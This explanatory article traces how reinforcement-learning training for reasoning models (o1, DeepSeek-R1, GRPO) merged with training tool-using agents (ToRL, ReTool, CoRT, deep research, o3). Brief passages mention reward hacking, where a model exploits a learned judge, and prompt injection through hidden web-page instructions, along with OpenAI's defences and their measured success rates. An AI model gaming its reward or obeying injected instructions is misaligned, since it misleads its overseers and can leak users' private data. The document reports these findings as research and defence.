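# How reasoning training and agent training for AI models have merged, and whether a line between them remains

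## What is reasoning reinforcement learning, and how did it work before tools?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Reasoning RL applies this to problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes at length before giving a final answer, and the scorer grades that answer. Agent RL applies the same method to tasks that require several actions, such as finding a fact on the web or repairing a program, where the result of each step affects the next.

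Training a model to solve maths problems in text once seemed different in kind from training one to browse websites and run code. Researchers disagree about whether it still is. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls agent RL a paradigm shift from earlier RL on language models, and connects the shift with models such as OpenAI's o3, which combined reasoning with tool use. Yet the algorithm that became known for its results on maths problems now also trains search agents, as in *CriticSearch* (2025), with little change to the formula. Judging the dispute first requires understanding how reasoning RL worked without tools.

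### The basic terms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on all the text so far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the text-only case in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written. The policy picks a token, and the next state is the old one with only that token added. The attempt ends when the model produces an end marker or uses up its token budget.

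One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is an *episode*, and its full record is the *trajectory*. An *outcome reward* is a single score given at the end, based on whether the result is correct. Suppose the model is asked how many prime numbers are below 1,000. It may write three pages of working, called its *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, and then answer 168. A checking program compares 168 with the stored answer and returns a 1. If the model had written the same working but answered 167, the program would have returned a 0.

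An agent's episode has more parts. The *environment* is whatever receives the model's actions during training and returns observations, such as a web browser or a software repository. A *tool call* is a marked piece of model output that makes an outside program run and return a result. With a code tool, a model answering the primes question could write a four-line program, call the tool to run it, get back 168 and copy that into its answer. The trajectory would then include the tool's output, which the model did not write.

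### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI brought reasoning RL to wide attention on 12 September 2024, when it announced its o1 models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale RL improved how o1 used its chain of thought, and accuracy rose both with more RL and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI tested the models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The announcement gave no details of the reward or the training tasks.

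*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o1 to use external tools, although people often treat it as a text-only model. In particular, o1 learned to write and run code so that it could test and repair a solution within a single attempt. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview, the early version it released in September 2024, to run code or edit files. The paper and OpenAI's original announcement of o1 both give the model a Codeforces programming rating of 1673, so they appear to describe the same model. This makes o1's better-known AIME score of 74% weak evidence for what training in text alone can achieve. Only o1-preview, which scored 44.6%, can safely be treated as text-only.

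DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, provided a cleaner example in January 2025 and described its method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the company applied RL directly to a base model that had only learned to continue text, with no worked examples to imitate. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then checked whether the answer was correct and whether the tags were in place, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

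The check was a deliberately crude program that, for a maths problem, compared the final answer with a reference and returned 1 or 0. DeepSeek left out proofs because such a program cannot easily tell a good proof from a bad one. It also chose not to use a second neural network to judge reasoning problems, having found that in long training runs the model being trained learns to exploit such a judge, a failure known as reward hacking. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) likewise distinguishes preference tuning, where a learned judge provides the reward, from RL with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check provides it.

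R1-Zero's average AIME score, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The revised version gives the final score as 77.9%. A majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Over that time, the traces grew longer, and the model began to stop partway, write "wait" and go back over its working.

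DeepSeek presented these habits as the result of RL alone, but when Liu and colleagues gave the same base model 500 competition problems before any RL, its answers already showed them. The researchers also found that R1-Zero's self-checking did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The gain on the exam is real, but it is harder to say how much of it came from new skill and how much from more reliable use of skill the model already had.

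DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in more stages. It started with supervised training on thousands of readable example traces, then ran two stages of RL with another round of supervised training between them. It used learned reward models to score general qualities such as helpfulness. On reasoning problems, each episode still consisted of one prompt, one long trace, one answer and one automatic check.

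### How GRPO turns scores into training

A single score carries little information on its own because it depends partly on how hard the question is. It is more useful to measure how much better or worse an attempt did than the model usually does on the same question. RL researchers call this difference the *advantage*.

The established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the usual result with a second network, called a value model or critic, that predicts the final reward from the text so far. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. DeepSeek also objected that the model often takes back earlier steps in a long trace, so a half-finished trace is a poor guide to the final score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a method without a critic, group relative policy optimization (GRPO),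 in which the model attempts the same question several times and the group's average score serves as the estimate.

Suppose a model attempts one question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 equals 6 × 0.25, but each correct attempt counts three times as much as each wrong one because correct attempts are rarer.

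The original formula then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread, which is about 0.43 here.

| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct attempts | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong attempts | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division and so uses the simpler numbers in the middle column. They objected that the division favours questions the model almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weights. If *p* is the model's success rate on a question, GRPO gives a small improvement on that question a weight of 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)). This weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 2.3 when it succeeds a quarter of the time,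 and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Under Dr. GRPO, the weight is always 1.

They also stopped dividing by the length of the attempt. That division gives each token in a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty it gives each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Some of the growth in trace length that DeepSeek and others reported may therefore come from the formula rather than from deeper thought.

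*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same value, regardless of which parts helped. If a correct attempt spent a page on a false start before recovering, the update reinforces that page too, and only comparison across many attempts separates helpful moves from useless ones. GRPO also needs attempts at the same question to earn different rewards. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A base model must therefore be able to solve some of its training problems by luck before RL can start to improve it.

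Two mechanisms keep the updates from changing the model too much. The first limits the credit a token gets once its probability has moved far from what it was when the model wrote the attempt. DeepSeek set this limit very loosely for R1, because a tight one cut off the learning signal for many tokens. The second is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 updates. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty. It is usually used to keep the model's outputs within the range that a learned reward model can score accurately, which is unnecessary when a program scores answers by comparing two numbers.

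On reasoning problems, a separate program scored the model's attempts. GRPO replaced the critic's estimate of the expected score. Popular accounts sometimes blur these roles. For example, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes GRPO as a technique by which the model scored its own attempts.

### Code in the grader and code in the episode

DeepSeek ran code throughout this training, even though R1 had no tools. The training data included 17,000 problems from programming competitions and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. On a competition problem, the model read the description, wrote its reasoning and a complete program, and stopped. The training system ran the program against hidden test cases only after the model had finished, then turned the outcome into a reward.

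To build those tests, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test inputs. It then threw out the tests that gave wrong results on solutions known to be correct, and kept the ones that caught solutions known to be faulty. The code executor was in the same part of the system as the program that matched maths answers, separate from the part where the model wrote its attempts. Running tests is slow, so DeepSeek ran them while the model wrote other attempts, which was possible because no attempt needed a test result before it was finished.

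#### Example: a program that crashes on an empty list

A model writes a sorting program that works on every input except an empty list, where it crashes. One of the hidden tests uses an empty list.

When only the grader runs the code, a program that crashes fails the test, the attempt scores 0, and the update makes the attempt's tokens slightly less likely. The error message never enters the model's input. The next attempt starts from the original prompt with no record of the crash, so the crash can affect it only through the small change in the model's weights.

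When the model can run code during an episode, it can test the program on an empty list before it answers. The error message appears in the trace, and the model adds a line to handle the case and runs the program again. Its final answer may then be correct in the same attempt.

The grader may run the same tests and return the same kind of score whether or not the model has a tool, but the model needs a different skill to earn that score. Without a tool, it has to work out in text what its program would do, whereas a model with one can run the program to find out, and training can reward it for choosing well what to try.

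DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but that an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build and it expected the next version to address the problem. By December 2025 it had released V3.2, which it had trained with tool use in mind, according to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*.

### Agent training in the same period

Agent training is older than o1. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the situation, including the question and the text of the current page. It had to reply with one command from a fixed list, such as search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The browser carried out the command, and the model received a new summary, which was its only memory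 of earlier steps. The limit on browsing actions varied from 20 to 100 per episode. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted.

A pre-trained model did not know the commands, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a reward model on most of them, and ran PPO with that model's score as the reward at the end of each episode. RL helped only modestly, with human judges preferring the largest RL model's answers to those of the same-sized imitation-only model 58% of the time. The preference rate rose to 68% when the researchers instead drew 64 answers from the imitation-only model and kept the one the reward model ranked highest, and they left RL out of the models they finally evaluated. Three years later, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for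 Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a similar loop with a full graphical browser, in which the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent supplies the next action.

WebGPT differed from R1-Zero in almost every respect. It relied on human demonstrations and a learned judge, and it issued short commands, whereas R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning. WebGPT's main score did, like R1-Zero's reward, arrive once, at the end. Most of the differences were choices that suited the models and tasks of the time, and a laboratory could change any of these and still have an agent. The exchange with the browser is harder to dismiss, because it added text to the episode that the model had not written and could not fully predict.

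GRPO can handle that exchange with one adjustment. *CriticSearch* describes the same calculation as DeepSeek's for its search agents, subtracting the group's mean and dividing the result by the standard deviation. The adjustment is that the update skips the text the search engine returned and covers only the model's reasoning, search queries and final answer.

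## How does a tool call enter a reasoning trace during training?

To call a tool, the model stops writing while an outside program runs, then continues with the result added to its input. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning because the calls and their results sit inside the reasoning trace. The RL formula hardly changes. The new work is in the software that runs the episodes and in deciding which parts of the finished text count in the update.

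### One episode, step by step

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company ByteDance trained a language model to solve competition maths problems using Python.

1. The training system gives the model a problem, along with instructions to put any code between a pair of tags.
2. The model reasons in ordinary text, then writes an opening tag and a program.
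3. When the model writes the closing tag, the system pauses generation and sends the program to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. The sandbox runs the program and returns whatever it printed, or an error message if it crashed.
5. The system puts that result between a second pair of tags, adds it to the end of the trace and restarts generation.
6. The model continues from the longer trace. It either writes another program, which sends the episode back to step 3, or gives its final answer.
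7. A checking program compares the final answer with the stored one and returns +1 if they match and −1 if they do not.

The reward depends only on the final answer. It ignores how many programs the model wrote and whether they ran.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, write the same loop as a short formula. Call the question *Q* and the trace after *k* calls *s*ₖ. From *Q* and *s*ₖ₋₁, the model produces some reasoning *r*ₖ and a program *c*ₖ. The interpreter *I* produces the output *o*ₖ = *I*(*c*ₖ). The new trace is the old one followed by those three pieces:

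*s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ + *c*ₖ + *o*ₖ

In text-only training, the trace grew only by tokens that the policy had picked. Here *o*ₖ comes from outside.

Pausing for tool calls slows training. R1's tests could run in the background, but when a model calls a tool during an attempt, the attempt cannot continue until the program finishes, and the chips that run the model sit idle. On the eight-GPU system that Li and colleagues used, an average training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls, 237 seconds with one call allowed per attempt and 288 seconds with two. Feng and colleagues reduced the delay by running many sandboxes in parallel. They also stored the model's internal calculations for the earlier text, so the model had to process only the new output after each call.

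Isolating the interpreter from the training system matters as well as speed. Li and colleagues first tried a faster interpreter without this isolation, but gave it up because one program with an illegal memory access could have crashed the whole training run.

### A problem with two calls

One example in *ReTool* is a competition problem about *N*, the largest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a number divisible by 7. The model must divide *N* by 1,000 and add the quotient to the remainder. After RL, the model solved the problem with two programs.

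| Part of the trajectory | Who or what wrote it | Counts in the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and problem | Researchers | No |
| Restates the problem and decides to find the remainders of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 on division by 7 | Model | Yes |
| First program, which calculates those remainders | Model | Yes |
| Output: 6, 2, 3, 1 | Sandbox | No |
| Notes that the four digits must satisfy several equations and decides to search for them | Model | Yes |
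| Second program, which tries possible digits, starting with 9 for the first one | Model | Yes |
| Output: *N* = 5694, quotient 5, remainder 694, sum 699 | Sandbox | No |
| Final answer: 699 | Model | Yes |

The answer is right: 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. The checker returns +1, and the update makes the model's own text more likely. GRPO would give each of the model's tokens equal credit, so the first program would get as much credit per token as the second, even though the second found the answer and the first did arithmetic that the model could probably have done without running code.

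Feng and colleagues compare this with a text-only attempt the model made before RL, which filled its trace with modular arithmetic and answered 629, from *N* = 5624. That number has the required property but is not the largest that does. The digits 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7, and the model chose 2. A program that searches every case avoids this mistake. However, the successful attempt had both the tool and the extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

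### Loss masking

Leaving the sandbox's tokens out of the update is called *loss masking*. The training program keeps a list with a 1 for each token in the trajectory that the model wrote and a 0 for each token it did not. It multiplies each token's term in the objective by its 1 or 0 and averages over the tokens marked 1. If a trajectory has 3,000 tokens after the prompt and 200 of them came from the sandbox, the average covers the other 2,800.

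The masked tokens stay in the trace, and the model's later text still depends on them, as the answer 699 depended on the second program's output. The mask only keeps the training update from counting them as tokens the model chose.

Without the mask, a correct attempt would teach the model to produce the line beginning "*N* = 5694" itself, and the model could learn to invent plausible results instead of waiting for real ones. Li and colleagues add that the mask stops the model from memorising particular outputs, and they report that it made training much more stable. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that it made collapse during training much less likely. The published tests of ToRL's settings cover the limit on calls and a penalty for broken code but not the mask, so the size of the mask's effect in ToRL is unknown.

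Masking can also cover text that the model wrote. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes supervised training on recorded agent attempts that contain mistakes. The developers left the mistakes in the text but masked them, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

### The experiments that established the method

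Researchers published three influential versions of this loop in 2025. Their scores are now out of date. ReTool's main model reached 49.3% on the 2025 AIME, and by that December V3.2 had reached 93.1%, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The comparisons within each experiment still matter because they show what the tool added.

#### ToRL: no demonstrations

Li and colleagues started from base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models from Alibaba, and gave them no examples of tool use to imitate, only a prompt to combine natural-language reasoning with programs. They collected 75,149 competition questions with checkable answers, narrowed them to 28,740 with a balanced spread of difficulty, and trained with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. By default, each attempt could run code only once.

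The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME, 14 percentage points more than the same base model after text-only RL. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.7%, up to 12 points more than its text-only counterpart. The paper plots accuracy against training steps for both kinds of run but does not state a total.

This comparison rests on a small sample. The AIME set has 30 problems and each model answered each problem once, so 43.3% is 13 problems and the 14-point gap is about four. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because the larger model also outscored its text-only counterpart on four other problem sets. The comparison is also weakened by unequal computing time, since a training step with one tool call took twice as long as a step without one and models were matched by number of steps.

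Although the models had no demonstrations to learn from, about 40% of their answers already contained code at the start of training. RL raised that share to 80% within 100 steps and made their use of code more effective.

The trained models used the tool in ways nobody had shown them. In one problem about twelve numbered balls, the model first concluded in text that one person held balls 2, 10 and 13, although there was no ball 13. It then wrote a program to check, got back 3, 10 and 12, and changed its answer.

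#### ReTool: demonstrations, then RL

Feng and colleagues started with supervised training of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gathered worked solutions written entirely in text and had a language model replace the hand calculations with programs and their outputs. They kept only the rewritten solutions that had the right format and still reached the correct answer. After training the model on this data for two passes, they ran RL with PPO, an older method that uses a critic.

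| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.7% | not given |
| Supervised start only, with the tool | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only RL, about 1,080 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| RL with the tool, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The text-only model also began with supervised training, on text solutions, so it is a fairer comparison than the untrained model. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each exam, so they are steadier than ToRL's. On the 2024 exam, training on the demonstrations alone matched text-only RL, and RL with the tool added another 26 points.

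The difference in steps probably overstates the time saved. If ReTool's steps took twice as long as text-only steps, as ToRL's did with one tool call, its 400 steps would take as long as 800 text-only steps, which is still fewer than the 1,080 needed without tools.

The model's behaviour also changed during RL. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to about 6,000. Their length fell sharply at first, as short programs replaced pages of arithmetic, and then rose a little as the programs became more complex. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code, the average program was nearly five times as long as before, and the first program came earlier in the response.

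Feng and colleagues also report that the model learned to repair its own code without being given examples of doing so. In a problem about making change with coins, one of its programs called a function, "greedy", that the program did not define. The sandbox returned an error, and the model wrote "Oops", explained that the functions had to be defined in the same place, and produced a version that ran. The claim that this skill emerged from RL is uncertain because the initial supervised training used long reasoning traces, which often include corrections in text. Base models can also check their own work before any RL, as Liu and colleagues found with the model behind R1-Zero.

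#### CoRT: teaching a reasoning model to trust the tool

*CoRT*, a paper with several authors from Alibaba's Qwen team, started from models that already reasoned at length in text. These models could use an interpreter if prompted. Adding one sentence about Python at the start of the reasoning raised the share of attempts containing code from 50% to 90% on a set of 100 problems. But the models used the interpreter badly. They worked through calculations in text before writing code for them, and often rechecked the computer's arithmetic in text afterward.

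The researchers corrected these habits with 30 examples they edited themselves. They inserted remarks that Python could do the work when a model began a tedious calculation, and that there was no need for doubt when it began to question an output. Supervised training on these examples, followed by training on the resulting model's best attempts, produced a 32-billion-parameter model that used about 30% fewer tokens on the hardest problems than a comparable text-only model.

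Because of limited resources, *CoRT* applies RL only to models with 1.5 billion parameters. RL raised one model's average over five maths tests from 50.5% to 58.3%, and raised another's, which had been trained to use code more efficiently, from 51.2% to 56.4%. *CoRT* has no text-only RL run from the same starting point. The closest comparison in its results is DeepScaleR, a text-only model of the same size, which averaged 56.3%. By that comparison, the tool added 2 points for the first model and 0.1 for the second, far less than in ReTool.

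### Choices in designing the loop

All three systems let the model continue after a program fails. *TORL* shortens the error message to its last line, such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined", because the rest is mostly file paths that take up space. *CoRT* keeps variables and functions available from one program to the next, as in a notebook, so a later program doesn't fail just because it uses something an earlier one defined.

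Raising ToRL's limit on tool calls from one to two improved average accuracy by about 2 points and made each training step about a fifth slower. When a model reached the limit, the system ignored any further code and the model had to finish in text. *CoRT* adds a message at that point telling the model to continue without Python, so that it does not wait for output from code that won't run.

None of the three systems gives extra reward for making a tool call. Li, Zou and Liu subtracted 0.5 from the reward for any attempt containing code that would not run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspected that the penalty pushed the model towards very simple programs. The penalty also lowers the reward for an attempt that hits an error, fixes it and reaches the right answer, so it works against the self-repair that error messages are meant to encourage. *CoRT* subtracts points only if every program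 in the attempt fails, so it does not penalize attempts that recover from an error. Feng and colleagues left code quality out of the reward, partly to give the model fewer ways to exploit it.

ToRL and ReTool both give a wrong answer a reward of −1, whereas DeepSeek gave it 0. This makes no difference under GRPO's original formula, which computes the same advantages on either scale.

The model has to produce some successful tool-using attempts before RL can help. ToRL relied on skills the base model already had, and ReTool taught them with demonstrations. DeepSeek found a cheaper method for V3.2. It had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote instructions telling the model to make tool calls while reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the resulting behaviour may be unreliable. The model produced the desired kind of attempt only occasionally, but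 this was enough to give RL something to reinforce.

### Keeping the reasoning between calls

In the maths problem above, the whole trace stayed in the model's input throughout. Chat systems, however, may save space by deleting a model's earlier reasoning when a new message arrives and keeping only its answers. This does little harm in a conversation made up of separate questions, but when the new message is a tool result, the deletion removes the reasoning that led to the call.

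DeepSeek changed its rule twice.

| | When a tool result arrives | When the user sends a new message |
|---|---|---|
| R1's rule, applied to tool use | Deletes earlier reasoning | Deletes earlier reasoning |
| V3.2 | Keeps it | Deletes it, but keeps tool calls and results |
| V4, in conversations with tool calls | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| V4, in ordinary conversations | Does not arise | Deletes it |

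R1 had no tools. When DeepSeek tried R1's rule in tool-using conversations, the model had to reason through the entire problem again after each call. V3.2's rule fixed this, but it depended on how the surrounding software labelled messages. Some agent programs, including Roo Code and Terminus, label tool results as user messages, which triggers the deletion of earlier reasoning. DeepSeek therefore recommended turning off V3.2's reasoning in such programs.

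V3.2 also still lost its reasoning whenever a user replied. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published on the day V4 was released, 24 April 2026, gives the example of a user who sends a follow-up after the agent has made several tool calls, so that the agent would have to reconstruct where it had got to. According to DeepSeek's technical report, also titled *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 keeps all the reasoning in conversations that involve tools.

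Keeping everything takes space. V3.2 could handle 128,000 tokens at once, and more than 20% of its web search test cases exceeded that limit. V4 can handle a million tokens. At that length, its larger version needs about a tenth of the memory V3.2 would need to store its calculations, which makes it practical to keep everything.

*GLM-5* distinguishes *interleaved thinking*, in which the model reasons before every tool call and every reply, from *preserved thinking*, in which the system keeps that reasoning in the input over later turns of the conversation. V3.2 had only interleaved thinking, since it reasoned between calls but lost that reasoning at the next user message. According to the paper, Anthropic's documentation for Claude introduced interleaved thinking, and Claude models have also used preserved thinking since Opus 4.5. GLM-5 also lets users switch reasoning on or off for each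 turn, so that simple requests cost less.

### Why training with many calls becomes unstable

By default, ToRL allowed one tool call per attempt, which avoided a problem with training models to make many calls. When models make many calls, accuracy often rises early in training and then falls, sometimes to zero. Research from 2026 has found several causes, one of which follows directly from the rules for keeping reasoning.

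#### Training on a different text from the one the model saw

PPO and GRPO limit each update using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, point out that this ratio is wrong if the system shortened the model's input during the episode but training uses the full transcript.

Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 after the system had deleted some earlier reasoning. Training then puts the reasoning back, and the model, with the same weights, gives the token a probability of 0.8. The ratio of the new probability to the old one should be 1, but it comes out as 1.6. With a typical upper limit of 1.2, the token adds nothing to the update if the attempt succeeded. If the attempt failed, the limit does not apply, and the update penalises the token at 1.6 times the normal strength. The error grows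 in later turns as more text is deleted.

The fix is to record exactly what the model saw at each turn and train on that. *RTPO* combines this with a different way of giving credit. It takes a finished attempt, goes back to the start of the last turn and has the model try several continuations from there, so that any consistent difference in score comes from that turn. It then updates the model and repeats the process for each earlier turn, working back to the first. On tests of multi-turn tasks, the method improved on training that scores whole attempts by 21.50% and on other turn-by-turn methods by 10.76%. It requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy for a Python session and much harder for a live website.

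#### Penalising tool calls for other mistakes

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a paper led by researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, identifies a cause that does not depend on deleted text. Its experiments use a common version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A tool call that works still gets a penalty if the model later makes a reasoning mistake. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its programs ran.

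A model that is struggling tends to write more code, so wrong attempts use the tool more than right ones and these penalties do not cancel out. The paper proves that the total credit for tool calls on a question is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones. This can happen even if most attempts are right.

In an example with eight attempts of three turns each, six attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75, so without dividing by the spread of the rewards, each right attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. Each right attempt uses 90 tokens for tool calls, and each wrong one uses 180.

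- The right attempts contribute 6 × 90 × 0.25 = +135.
- The wrong attempts contribute 2 × 180 × −0.75 = −270.

The total is −135. Three-quarters of the attempts succeeded, yet the update on balance discourages the calls that the model made.

Two other effects make this worse. Many training programs average over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long attempts more weight, and wrong attempts are often long. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the credit for tool calls from positive to negative. Models also tend to call the tool again after an error, and each retry adds tool-call tokens to an attempt that will probably fail. Returning error messages is sensible, but it can worsen the problem by prompting these retries.

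The proposed fix has three parts. First, it raises the advantage of every tool-call token on a question by the same amount until their average is no longer negative. In the example, the 900 tool-call tokens average −0.15, so the program adds 0.15 to each. Tokens in right attempts then get +0.40 and those in wrong attempts get −0.60. The sum over all 900 tokens is now zero, and the gap between right and wrong attempts is unchanged. Second, the method compares the scores of attempts that used the tool with those that answered directly, and adjusts the decision to call accordingly. Third, it stores calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

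Together these raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing any one part from the smaller model's training lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points.

In the same experiments, ReTool's method gave these small models almost no benefit over text-only GRPO. It averaged 28.59% and 36.76%, while text-only GRPO averaged 28.33% and 36.37%. In contrast, the tool raised the score of ReTool's own 32-billion-parameter model by 27 points on the 2024 AIME. The training data and tests differed, so size may not be the only reason, but ReTool's large gain does not carry over to every model.

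#### Losing the format of a call

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a more sudden failure in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. RL alone reduced one model's score from 3.5% to 0% and the other's from 12.5% to 1.5%. The first model ended up producing only the token that opens a tool call and then the token that ends the turn, because RL had made these special tokens so likely that they displaced all others.

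The collapsed model could still use tools, but not with the call format used in its training tasks. On a separate benchmark that used that format, it scored 0, against 31.6% for the original model. When the benchmark used its own format, the collapsed model scored 24.75%, close to the original's 26.00%.

Hao and colleagues found that supervised training before RL did not reliably prevent collapse, since one of the two models still fell to 0 afterwards. Alternating between supervised training and RL worked better. Whenever every attempt at a task failed, they trained the model on a correct solution and then returned to RL, which brought the models to 20.0% and 23.25%. Adding written comments on what had gone right and wrong in earlier attempts raised the first model to 25.75% but lowered the second to 19.5%.

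Supervised examples kept the first model's tool calls working by tying it more closely to the format it practised, so it did worse on the benchmark with the unfamiliar format. There it scored 8.75% after alternating training and 12.00% with the written comments, less than half its score before any training.

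## What have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed about training reasoning with tools?

The papers on ToRL, ReTool and CoRT describe their training data, rewards and comparison runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have much stronger models and publish much less about how they train them, often only a few sentences in a launch announcement or safety document. OpenAI's statements establish that it used RL to teach reasoning models to browse the web and run code, but not how it combined that training with training on text problems.

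Many of the companies' statements about tools describe products, which makes them weak evidence about training. If a company says its model can search the web while reasoning, much of that behaviour may come from the software and instructions around the model. In CoRT, for example, adding one sentence about Python made the models write code far more often. Statements about training are more useful because they describe what the model practised or what the company rewarded.

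### Deep research

OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations, on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained the model on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same RL methods as for o1. OpenAI had not described those methods in detail.

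OpenAI's announcement describes the training as "end-to-end" RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. The term usually means that developers use the score for the final result to train every step, instead of training separate components to choose searches and read pages. OpenAI says this training taught the model to plan a series of steps, respond to what it found and backtrack when necessary.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document, gave more detail. OpenAI trained the model on new browsing datasets, where it learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python in a sandbox. It also learned to reason across many websites to find a specific fact or write a long report. A reasoning model graded the responses, using a known correct answer for some tasks and a rubric, or list of criteria, for open-ended ones.

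As an example of a question that calls for Python, OpenAI asks what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. Unlike a long report, that question has a single right answer, so a grader could mark it much as DeepSeek's program marked maths problems. OpenAI used a model as the judge, and so accepted the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek had avoided on R1's reasoning problems.

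Browsing also required new safety training. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant for the model, which is called prompt injection, and OpenAI added training data to make the model less likely to follow them. In text tests, five kinds of attack succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time against a version without the extra safety training, and at most 0.5% of the time against the released version. In tests that included images, the success rate of the most successful attack fell from 18.5% to 2.6%. OpenAI also prevented the model from opening web addresses it had made up, so that an attacker could not trick it into sending private data inside a link. This protection is part of the product and involves no training.

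Both documents describe the model as a version of o3 optimised for browsing, although OpenAI did not release o3 itself until April. OpenAI may have trained a general reasoning model first and then given it browsing tasks, or mixed reasoning and browsing tasks from the start; its description of the training is consistent with both.

At launch, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, while o1 scored 9.1%. It is unclear how much of the 17.5-point difference came from the browsing training, because deep research also used a newer model and could look things up during the test, which o1 could not.

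### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) states that it used RL to train both models to use tools, and that this taught them to reason about when to use a tool as well as how. In the company's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from utility companies, write a forecast in Python, draw a graph and explain the result. If the first search turns up too little, it can try another.

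OpenAI writes in the system card for the two models that they may crop an image, search the web or analyse data with Python during their chain of thought. ReTool also makes tool calls within the chain of thought, but with fewer tools and a much weaker model.

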